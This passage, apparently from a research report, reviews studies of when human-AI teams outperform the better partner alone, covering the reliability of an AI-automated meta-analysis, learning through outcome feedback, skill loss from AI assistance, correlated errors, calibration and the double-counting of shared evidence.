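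The result for explanations is statistically stronger, but it's easy to overrate because it concerns augmentation, which doesn't require good judgement, as the earlier coin-tossing example showed. If a fluent explanation persuades the person in that example to accept every answer from the AI, she gains ten points, but the team only equals the AI. Evidence that explanations helped people reject wrong answers would be far more useful, but a difference in augmentation can't provide it.

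### How far to trust an automated review

The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full review and extraction. They describe this as a sanity check, because the samples were small and they did the checking themselves. They also built an auditing agent on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and had it recheck 30 randomly chosen papers per stage:

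- At screening, it agreed with the original agent on 90% of the decisions. The disagreements were borderline cases.
- At full review, it agreed on 83%. It disagreed where it could not get the full text.
- At extraction, it found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size.

The last result is reassuring, but with only 30 papers checked, there could still be errors in up to about 10% of papers. The 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the screening agent rejected 84% of all records, and two agents that each rejected 84% at random would agree 74% of the time.

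The audit is also poorly suited to finding missed studies, because a random sample of 30 screened records would contain only about 25 rejected ones. If 2% of the 13,092 rejected records were eligible, the review would have missed about 260 papers, more than half as many as it included, yet a sample of 25 rejected records would contain none of them 60% of the time. Missing papers would bias the averages only if their results differed from those of the included papers, and nobody knows whether they do. Vaccaro and colleagues list missed studies among the errors that a larger, independent audit should measure. They add that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't establish accuracy.

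A comparison with a human-made review would be a better test, and another group has tried one with a different system. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat a published meta-analysis of whether language models are more persuasive than people. The agents included five of its seven studies and three others, one of which was off-topic. They missed one of the remaining two studies because they could not retrieve its full text. Their pooled effect was 0.14, compared with 0.02 in the original. An error of that size would not cast doubt on the finding that AI helps people on average. But it is as large as the difference between the 2024 and 2026 synergy estimates, which is another reason not to interpret that difference as a decline.

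Labels such as "division of labour" or "explanation" are probably less reliable than the numbers, because they require judging how an experiment worked. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara (2026) discusses a test in which eight language models took under an hour to extract data that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched human coders on 82% and 85% of free-text fields but only 58% and 66% of multiple-choice fields. The models in AutoAnalysis are newer and may well do better. Random mislabelling usually makes groups look more alike, so it would tend to hide real moderators rather than create false ones. In a very small group, though, a single wrong label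 could shift the result either way.

The funnel-plot asymmetry described earlier (p < 0.001 on Egger's test) concerns augmentation, not automation, and may mean that small experiments inflate the augmentation estimate. The researchers examined it with trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the plot and adds invented ones to balance it. The method added none, so the estimate stayed at 0.53. They caution that this can't settle whether the estimate is inflated, and because the review excludes unpublished work, it would miss any experiments that journals rejected.

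### Published experiments test old models

Automatic updating shortens the wait between an experiment's publication and its inclusion in a meta-analysis. In 2024 that wait was more than a year even for the newest papers. Updating does not shorten the time researchers spend recruiting participants, writing up the results and going through peer review, during which companies release new models.

Medicine has the best measurements of this delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured how old the newest model named in each study was when the study came out. The average age rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. AutoAnalysis excludes preprints, so its delay is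 probably closer to that of the trials.

The gap between trials and preprints arose mostly because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, often GPT-3.5 or an unspecified version of ChatGPT. Slow research was not the main reason. Among studies of model families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs, although there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could avoid some of the delay by choosing a newer model when they register a trial.

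A study can fall behind because of its age, but also because researchers chose a cheaper and weaker model when a better one was available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the models in 12,668 papers from several fields with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper's best model trailed by 10.5 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median lag was only 3.5 points.

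Experiments with older models probably understate augmentation by current models on the same tasks, because people gain more when the AI is stronger. This bias runs opposite to the inflation from small experiments, and the net effect is unknown.

The synergy estimate is probably too favourable to teams. A stronger AI leaves fewer errors for a person to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. In the earlier example, a person who was right on 70 of 100 cases worked with an AI that was right on 80, and had to resolve 25 of their 38 disagreements (66%) correctly to beat the AI. If the AI were right on 90 cases, again with independent errors, the person alone would be right on 7 cases and the AI alone on 27. The person would then have to resolve 28 of the 34 disagreements (82%) correctly.

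People may also make less effort to correct an AI that is much better than they are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical cases and call this a "dominance trap", which can prevent synergy. Someone who accepts every answer does exactly as well as the AI, so complete deference would rule out positive synergy but raise negative synergy to zero. The largest losses should occur when people overrule a much better AI as often as they overruled a weaker one.

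Newer models might also help teams more than this suggests. Campagner and colleagues found that teams can still achieve synergy when people are biased towards accepting the AI's answers, provided that the human and the AI tend to make different errors. Newer models might also be better at flagging doubtful answers, and people may use them for harder tasks on which humans still do better. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a result isn't wrong just because it came from an old model, and that only repeating the study with a newer one can show whether the result still holds. A direct test would use the same tasks and participants with an older and a newer model, and also test each model alone.

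## Whether people could learn when to trust the AI: a reanalysis

In a reanalysis published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, Berger and colleagues argue that people in the 2024 meta-analysis's experiments had almost no chance to learn when to trust the AI. If so, the negative average underestimates what human-AI teams can do.

The argument draws on older research on judgement. People who only read a description of a task's probabilities often decide badly, but people who experience the task many times come close to what probability theory recommends. A researcher who used only written descriptions would conclude that people can't handle probability.

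### What the experiments let people learn

Two researchers independently read each of the 74 papers and recorded features that help or hinder learning, and Berger settled their disagreements. Outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case, mattered most to the argument. Only 10 of the 74 papers included it, and they supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

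This neglect goes beyond the 74 papers. Berger and colleagues cite a survey by Vivian Lai and others in which only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making gave outcome feedback.

A participant learns fairly little from 30 cases, even with feedback on every one. In the earlier example, the person is right on 70% of cases and the AI on 80%, with independent errors. Only the cases where they disagree show which is better, and there are about 11 of those in 30. By chance, roughly one participant in seven would outscore the AI over 30 cases and could reasonably decide to trust her own answers. Over 300 cases, only about one in 500 would outscore it.

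### Synergy with and without feedback

The researchers then compared synergy in experiments with and without feedback, and did the same for the 172 effect sizes from conditions in which the AI explained its answers:

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 0.92 |
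| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 17 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 4.0 |

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a non-zero effect than an effect of exactly zero. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 4 raises the probability of a non-zero effect to 80%, and one of 17 raises it to about 94%. A Bayes factor near 1 barely changes the probability.

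Teams given explanations without feedback did worse than the better partner, and theirs is the only interval that clearly excludes zero. The interval for teams given neither just touches zero, and both intervals for teams given feedback include it. The reanalysis therefore gives fairly good evidence of a loss in one group but does not establish a gain in any.

The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger when the AI gives explanations. Across all the experiments, synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback (interval −0.01 to 0.69), with a Bayes factor of only 2.4. Among experiments with explanations, it was 0.60 higher (0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21. Among those without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favours no difference.

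This pattern could account for the 2024 finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations made no difference to synergy. Of the effect sizes with explanations, 86% had no feedback. The average of the two groups in the table, weighted by size, is −0.22, close to the −0.25 that Vaccaro and colleagues reported for explanations. If half of the effect sizes with explanations had also had feedback and the group averages had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about zero.

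However, part of the more favourable picture comes from a change of statistical method. An overall average should lie between the averages of its groups, but the 2024 estimate of −0.23 for the whole collection is lower than the new estimates for experiments with feedback (0.12) and without it (−0.17). Feedback can't explain why the estimate is higher even for experiments without it. Berger and colleagues fitted many models, including some that assume no effect and some that allow for publication bias, and gave more weight to those that accounted better for the data. This can pull estimates towards zero.

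### Why an explanation might need feedback

Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is. An explanation gives people extra information, such as which features of a scan the AI relied on, but they also have to learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers.

In the earlier example, the person and the AI disagree on 38 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them and the person in 14. Suppose the AI gives an unusually long explanation in 10 of the 14 cases it gets wrong, but in only 6 of the 24 it gets right. With feedback, the person can learn that the AI is more likely to be wrong when its explanation is long. If she then overrules the AI after long explanations and follows it after short ones, she resolves 10 + 18 = 28 disagreements correctly. The team scores 84, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

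Without feedback, she might take length as a sign of careful reasoning. If she follows the AI after long explanations and overrules it after short ones, she resolves only 6 + 4 = 10 disagreements correctly. The team then scores 66, which is worse than she would have done alone, even though the explanations contained the same useful information.

The mechanism is plausible, but people can also benefit from an explanation without feedback. If the AI points to a sentence in a contract or shows its calculation, the person may be able to check the answer directly. Explanations without feedback should do the most harm when people can't check them and have to judge the answer by how convincing the explanation seems.

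What people learn from feedback also matters. In the example, someone who learned only that the AI is usually better would follow it every time and score 80, which removes the loss but produces no synergy. To score higher, she has to learn which cases are the exceptions. Using case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This is direct evidence of learning, but learning to side with the better partner can at most bring a team level with that partner.

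### How far the reanalysis supports the argument

None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it. The reanalysis therefore compares different experiments, with the same risk of confounding as for any other moderator. The Max Planck Neuroscience press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) repeats the researchers' caution that stronger causal conclusions require experiments that vary learning opportunities directly.

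The most obvious rival explanation is whether the human or the AI was better alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, synergy was 1.00 higher when the human was better than when the AI was. For this to account for the whole 0.60 difference among experiments with explanations, the share of comparisons in which the human was better would have to be 60 percentage points higher with feedback than without it. That is a large imbalance, but it could happen in a group of 24 effect sizes. A smaller imbalance could account for part of the difference.

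To check for confounding, Berger and colleagues added each of the 2024 moderators to the feedback model, one at a time. The effects kept the same direction in all 12 models, which makes it less likely that any single moderator explains the result. But an effect can shrink considerably without changing direction, and testing moderators one at a time can't rule out that several together explain the result.

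The small number of papers is a bigger worry than the small number of effect sizes. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint, only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations. Their tasks included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, classifying product reviews and labelling images. All 24 effect sizes in the key group therefore come from at most four papers, so one unusual paper could shift the estimate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, by the supplement's count. The counts listed for individual tasks add up to only about 70, so it's unclear how much the other papers contributed.

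The reanalysis gives no sign that telling people the correct answers helped when they had no explanations, although it can't rule out a modest benefit. This feedback should have helped if the main problem were that people didn't know how good the AI was. The result fits better with the narrower idea that people misread explanations until feedback corrects them.

The reanalysis may understate how much feedback can help, because most of the papers report only average performance over the whole session. That average combines the early cases, before anyone could have learned much, with the later ones. Berger and colleagues recommend that future meta-analyses use performance in later cases, which would require researchers to share the results of individual trials.

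They also cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and two colleagues that in some such experiments, even a perfectly rational participant would not have had enough information to identify the correct answer. Participants' mistakes would then not be evidence that people are biased in how they use AI advice. This is a fair objection to blaming the participants, but the teams still did worse than the AI would have done alone. If employees get no more information than the participants did, their employer would see the same loss in performance.

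A programmer can often run code within minutes and see whether it works, but many jobs offer as little feedback as the experiments did, or less. A radiologist may learn of a missed tumour years later or not at all, and a judge who demands cash bail never finds out whether it was needed. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. In such jobs, an employer could let staff practise with the AI on old cases whose outcomes are known, though the reanalysis doesn't test whether what they learn would carry over to new cases.

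The researchers deposited their data in August 2025 under the title "Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy". The published title is more cautious, calling learning "an understudied but promising lever", and suits the evidence better. A direct test would randomly assign participants to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and give each participant several hundred cases.

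It is also unclear whether the result applies to generative AI. Stefan Herzog, who co-led the study, says in the press release that chatbots could make it easier to give people personalised explanations and feedback. He adds that a chatbot's answers can be wrong, so they don't count as independent feedback. A person who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was right may get the same mistake again.

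### Keeping the skill to work without AI

Herzog also warns that people who hand mental work to an AI may learn less or lose skills. This is a separate problem from learning when to trust the AI, because a person could become very good at spotting its weak answers while getting worse at the task.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants to test how AI assistance affects people's own performance. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. They measured how readily people gave up by whether they skipped problems.

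| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The AI's help produced human augmentation while it was available, but it left people worse at solving the next few problems on their own.

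The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, and the gap fell to 6 points.

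In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This suggests that asking for hints is safer, but participants chose how to use the AI. The few who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group, who had also worked without AI. These non-users and the control group did not differ significantly on the pretest, so the pretest evidently missed some differences in ability or motivation. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

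In the fraction experiments, the control group worked on 11 or 12 problems without help before the final test. Anyone who copied the AI's answers missed that practice, which may explain the gap, so the experiments don't show that AI erased a skill people already had. Each session took about 15 minutes, the final test followed immediately, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with regular use. They also cite an earlier trial in which GPT-4 harmed high school students' later performance in mathematics, and a version designed to tutor them partly reduced the harm.

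Outcome feedback did not prevent the drop in the fraction experiments. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, but those who copied the AI's answers would seldom have seen this feedback. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solution to each problem, so participants had no reason to learn when to distrust it. The experiments therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that feedback helps people rely on AI at the right times.

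The two kinds of learning affect each other, because a person needs some skill of her own to correct an AI. Suppose the accuracy of the person in the earlier example falls from 70% to 64%, while the AI stays at 80% and their errors remain independent. She would then have to resolve more than 69% of their disagreements correctly to beat the AI, up from 63%. Yet the AI could look more useful than before if the team were compared with her unaided work. If the team still scored 77%, its gain over the human alone would rise from 7 points to 13, entirely because her unaided accuracy had fallen.

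## Fake reviews, satellite images and birds: why the advised human wins or loses

In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The 225 participants, all online workers, each did 30 cases of one task: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or naming birds. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer to each case, and a third saw both the answer and the AI's accuracy on the types of cases it often got wrong.

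The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from two groups it handled poorly, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks or photographs of two similar woodpeckers. Its overall accuracy was 73% (22 of 30), but the researchers told participants it was 90%.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
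| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | No significant change from human alone |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the 69% and 90% to people working with the AI, but these figures probably come from the group that also received the warnings. Consistent with this, Cabrera and colleagues found that this group beat unaided people by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. They report synergy only for birds with warnings. Advice without warnings didn't significantly raise overall accuracy on any task.

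The satellite task also fits poorly with the idea that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI. People outperformed the AI by the most on this task, yet gained nothing overall. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that 90% accuracy left little room for improvement and that participants noticed the AI's errors without a warning.

The warnings worked differently in the other two tasks. In the bird task, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse on the woodpeckers than people without AI, and the warning removed that loss. In the review task, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases they described. The gain came from the ordinary cases, where people followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know how to act on these warnings. But a review is either real or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer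 is right 80% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about reviews could have followed the AI on the 20 ordinary cases, reversed its answers on the other 10, and scored 26 out of 30, or 87%.

The groups were small, with about 25 people each, and the confidence interval for the gain on birds runs from 0 to 16 points. The experiment is better evidence of how advice can help or mislead than of how often teams achieve synergy.

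### When overruling the AI pays

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person ends up right in a share *r* of the cases where the AI is right, and in a share *s* of the cases where it is wrong. The team's accuracy is then:

a·r + (1 − a)·s

The team beats the AI if this is greater than *a*, which simplifies to:

(1 − a)·s > a·(1 − r)

The left side is the AI's errors that the person fixes, and the right side is its correct answers that she spoils. To reach 90% with an AI that was right 73% of the time, the people naming birds must have fixed at least 63% of its errors, even if they spoiled none of its correct answers. If the people judging reviews fixed half of the AI's errors, their score of 69% means they spoiled 24% of its correct answers, which is too many to match the AI alone.

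The next table shows the largest share of correct answers that a person can spoil before the team falls below the AI.

| AI alone is right | If she fixes 50% of its errors | If she fixes 80% of its errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 73% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

As AI improves, a person's changes to its answers can start to lower accuracy instead of raising it. Someone who fixes half of the AI's errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers raises accuracy to 79% when the AI is right 73% of the time, but lowers it to 88% when the AI is right 95% of the time.

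In a yes-or-no task, the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. The person in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time alone, is right in only 37% of her disagreements with the AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, she would be right in 11%. To justify overriding a very accurate AI, she needs unusually strong evidence about the case, beyond her ordinary opinion.

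The condition gives all errors equal weight. If each error she fixes would have done ten times as much harm as each error she introduces, she could change up to 26% of the correct answers from an AI that is 95% accurate to wrong ones and still reduce the total harm.

A low *s* doesn't prove that she reasoned badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, mixes up two problems. She may misjudge how accurate the AI is, or she may fail to make the best use of what she can see in each case. Telling her the AI's accuracy could fix only the first problem.

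Some teams meet the condition. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with AI generally did better than both unaided reviewers and the AI. They did better than unaided reviewers because they gained more from the AI's good advice than they lost from its bad advice. They also caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they outperformed it because they corrected more errors than they introduced.

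### How shared errors limit the team

A person can fix an error only if she recognises it, which is less likely when she would have made the same mistake. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time and the AI 75%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases, so at least one is right in 95%. If the AI is wrong in every case where the human is wrong, at least one is right in only 80%, and a team that chooses between their answers can't beat the human.

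Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. With error rates e_H and e_A and a correlation φ between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

e_H·e_A + φ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_A(1 − e_A))

For the 80% human and the 75% AI, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | At least one right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
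| 0.6 | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| 0.87 (full overlap) | 20.0% | 80.0% |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured this overlap with questions on topics such as deceptive AI and bias. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the panel or the AI would have been right in 87% of cases. The actual figure was 78% to 79%, because their errors had a correlation of 0.41. The errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, and at least one model was right in only 74.9% of cases. The human panel was therefore a more useful partner for an AI than another AI of similar accuracy.

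This advantage may grow as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors with one another, but it did not test whether these models also share more errors with people.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and an AI's before adopting it. A hospital would need its clinicians' unaided answers, the AI's answers, and the correct diagnoses for the same cases. More cases would make the estimate more precise. If the true rate at which both are wrong is 12%, a sample of 200 cases would give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

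Overlap matters even more when people don't know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a forecaster who knows only that the AI's forecasts contain at least some minimum of useful information. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can always improve her forecasts on average by giving the AI a small weight. If the errors are positively correlated, the part of the AI's forecast that differs from hers might point the wrong way. She is sure to gain only if the correlation is small relative to the AI's minimum quality and the noise in her own forecasts. This condition is harder to meet when she is a better forecaster.

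Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in the forecasting and social science data they examined. Asking a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not always remove it. Their result concerns gains over the human alone, so synergy would be even harder to guarantee.

### Why averaging performance can't produce synergy

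Different strengths help only if the team relies on the right partner in the right cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove this with a model in which cases fall into several types. The human and the algorithm each have an average error on each type. The proof rests on two assumptions:

- The team's error on a type depends only on the human's error and the algorithm's error on that type.
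- The team's error lies between those two.

The team's error on each type is then a weighted average of the human's and the algorithm's errors. If the human's weight w is the same for every type, the team's overall error is w·H + (1 − w)·A, where H and A are the overall errors of the human and the algorithm. A weighted average of two numbers can't be lower than the smaller one, so the team can't beat the better partner. Synergy is also impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type.

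Their examples show what varying the weight can achieve. A doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. In both examples, the doctor's average error is 0.75 grades and the algorithm's is 0.50. The doctor's own judgement gets a weight of 25% for type 1 and 75% for type 2.

| Example | Type 1: doctor, algorithm | Type 2: doctor, algorithm | Team average |
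| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller differences | 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences | 1.15, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.45 |

The doctor is equally good at choosing whom to trust in both examples, but the team beats the algorithm only in the second. Equal weighting on every case would give an error of 0.625 in both examples.

When the algorithm is the better partner overall, rearranging Donahue and colleagues' condition gives the team's gain over it:

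gain = Cov(w, a_i − h_i) − (H − A)·(average w)

Here a_i and h_i are the errors of the algorithm and the human on type i. The covariance measures how strongly the human's weight rises on the types where the algorithm is worse. The second term is the error added by giving weight to the human, who is weaker on average. In the second example the gain is 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.05 grades, and in the first it is 0.100 − 0.125, a loss of 0.025.

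In the model, a team with synergy must do worse than the unaided human on at least one type of case. If the team did better on every type, the second assumption would mean that the algorithm also did better than the human on every type, which rules out synergy. In the second example, the doctor's error on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46, so if the types were groups of patients, the second group would have been better off without the algorithm.

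The proof covers averages of error rates, not averages of numerical estimates. If a person values a house at 180,000 dollars, an AI values it at 220,000, and it sells for 200,000, the average is exactly right although both estimates are wrong, which breaks the second assumption. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) shows that averaging numerical estimates can be more accurate than always picking the better of the two, which is the best that choosing between them can achieve.

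### Why confidence isn't a safe guide

People often try to decide whom to trust by asking who is more confident. This can fail even if both partners judge their own confidence perfectly. Consider an invented clinic with 200 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Actually ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 80% | 80% | 70 |
| 90 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
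| 10 | 80% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 10 |

Both partners are calibrated, so their probabilities match how often patients are ill. For example, the doctor gives 100 patients an 80% chance of illness, and 80 of them are ill. Each partner alone classifies 170 patients correctly, or 85%. When they disagree, the partner who says 10% is more confident, and the two probabilities average 45%. So a team that follows the more confident partner would call the 20 patients they disagree on healthy, and so would a team that averages the probabilities. Either team would score 80%, worse than either partner alone.

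Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions does worse than the weaker partner in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same partner. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common, but it does show that good calibration alone can't rule them out. The clinic would also need records of what happened when the doctor and the AI disagreed. In this example, all such patients were ill, so a clinic with those records could score 90%.

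The theorem allows one exception, because it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain. Campagner and colleagues discuss a related idea, the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" case. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A person could therefore leave most decisions to the AI and step in only for obvious errors, but in practice this works only if she is almost always right when she is certain.

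Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a threshold for the correlation between the partners' errors. They argue that above this threshold, no rule based on the partners' answers and confidence can produce synergy. They tested the threshold on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Combining the answers by formula raised accuracy by 4.2 points over the better partner when the correlation was below the threshold, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points when it was above.

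The exact threshold is hard to trust, though. If both partners have accuracy *a*, the formula reduces to a²/(1 − a). This gives 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy, yet they apply a simplified version at 80%, where they put the threshold at 0.8. Even at that correlation, at least one partner would be right in 83.2% of cases, so a team that could tell which one was right would still achieve synergy.

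Their data do support the more modest conclusion that pairs gain more when their members differ more in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gains averaged 5.8 points in the pairs that differed most and 2.1 points in the pairs that differed least. An AI that signals when it is likely to be wrong may therefore help a team more than its accuracy alone would suggest.

### Counting the same evidence twice

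A person who receives advice also has to judge how much of it is new. If a radiologist and an AI notice the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had noticed different signs. Treating shared evidence as if it were independent is called correlation neglect.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models each partner's evidence as a set of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A perfectly rational person allows for the overlap and never does worse on average than the better partner alone. A person with complete correlation neglect adds all of the AI's evidence to her own, so she counts the shared clues twice.

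Suppose a person has 30 equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time alone. The AI has no clues that she lacks. The model gives these results if she counts the AI's evidence as new:

| AI's clues, all shared | AI alone | Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 63.4% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 78.6% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 79.1% |
| 30 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The team does worse than the person alone because the repeated clues get too much weight. If those clues are misleading, her other clues are less able to outweigh them. Giving the AI 10 clues instead of 5 makes the AI better but the team slightly worse. When the AI has 30, every clue counts twice, so their relative weights are correct again.

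Some distrust can reduce the damage. If she gives the AI's evidence half its normal weight, the team with the 10-clue AI scores 79.5% instead of 78.6%. A weak AI can harm her only if the overlap is above 50% at full weight, or above 75% at half weight. But distrust also means she makes less use of the AI's new information, so a strong AI overtakes the team sooner. In Kong and colleagues' model, the range of AI ability that produces synergy also narrows as overlap grows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a related model, in which extra information never worsens a rational person's decisions on average, but can under correlation neglect.

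According to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the research, high overlap and strong correlation neglect make the team worse than either partner. The theorem shows only that the team can be worse than the human alone, and in the table the team always does at least as well as the AI. The effect is also small, because in this model double-counting can never put the team more than about 1.4 points below the better partner if the person otherwise gives the AI its proper weight.

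Kong and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Overall, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with AI. With GPT-4o, the team scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% the AI scored alone. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, which is not a significant difference.

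The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have. The estimated overlap between their evidence and the AI's was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double-counting to do much harm. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect. The GPT-4o team lost to the AI mainly because people trusted the AI too little.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the two answers based on the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, while the real workers did so 70% of the time. The rule raised accuracy to 87.7%, still just below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Kong and colleagues suggest the workers had an advantage because they could read the AI's answer and judge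 its reasoning.

Double-counting may be a bigger danger when people consult several AI systems, since the systems share many errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) gave quiz teams answers from two AIs. When a team was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Some of this is reasonable, because agreement is usually evidence that an answer is right. But two AIs that strongly tend to make the same errors provide much less evidence than two independent advisers, and the quiz results don't show whether the teams allowed for that.

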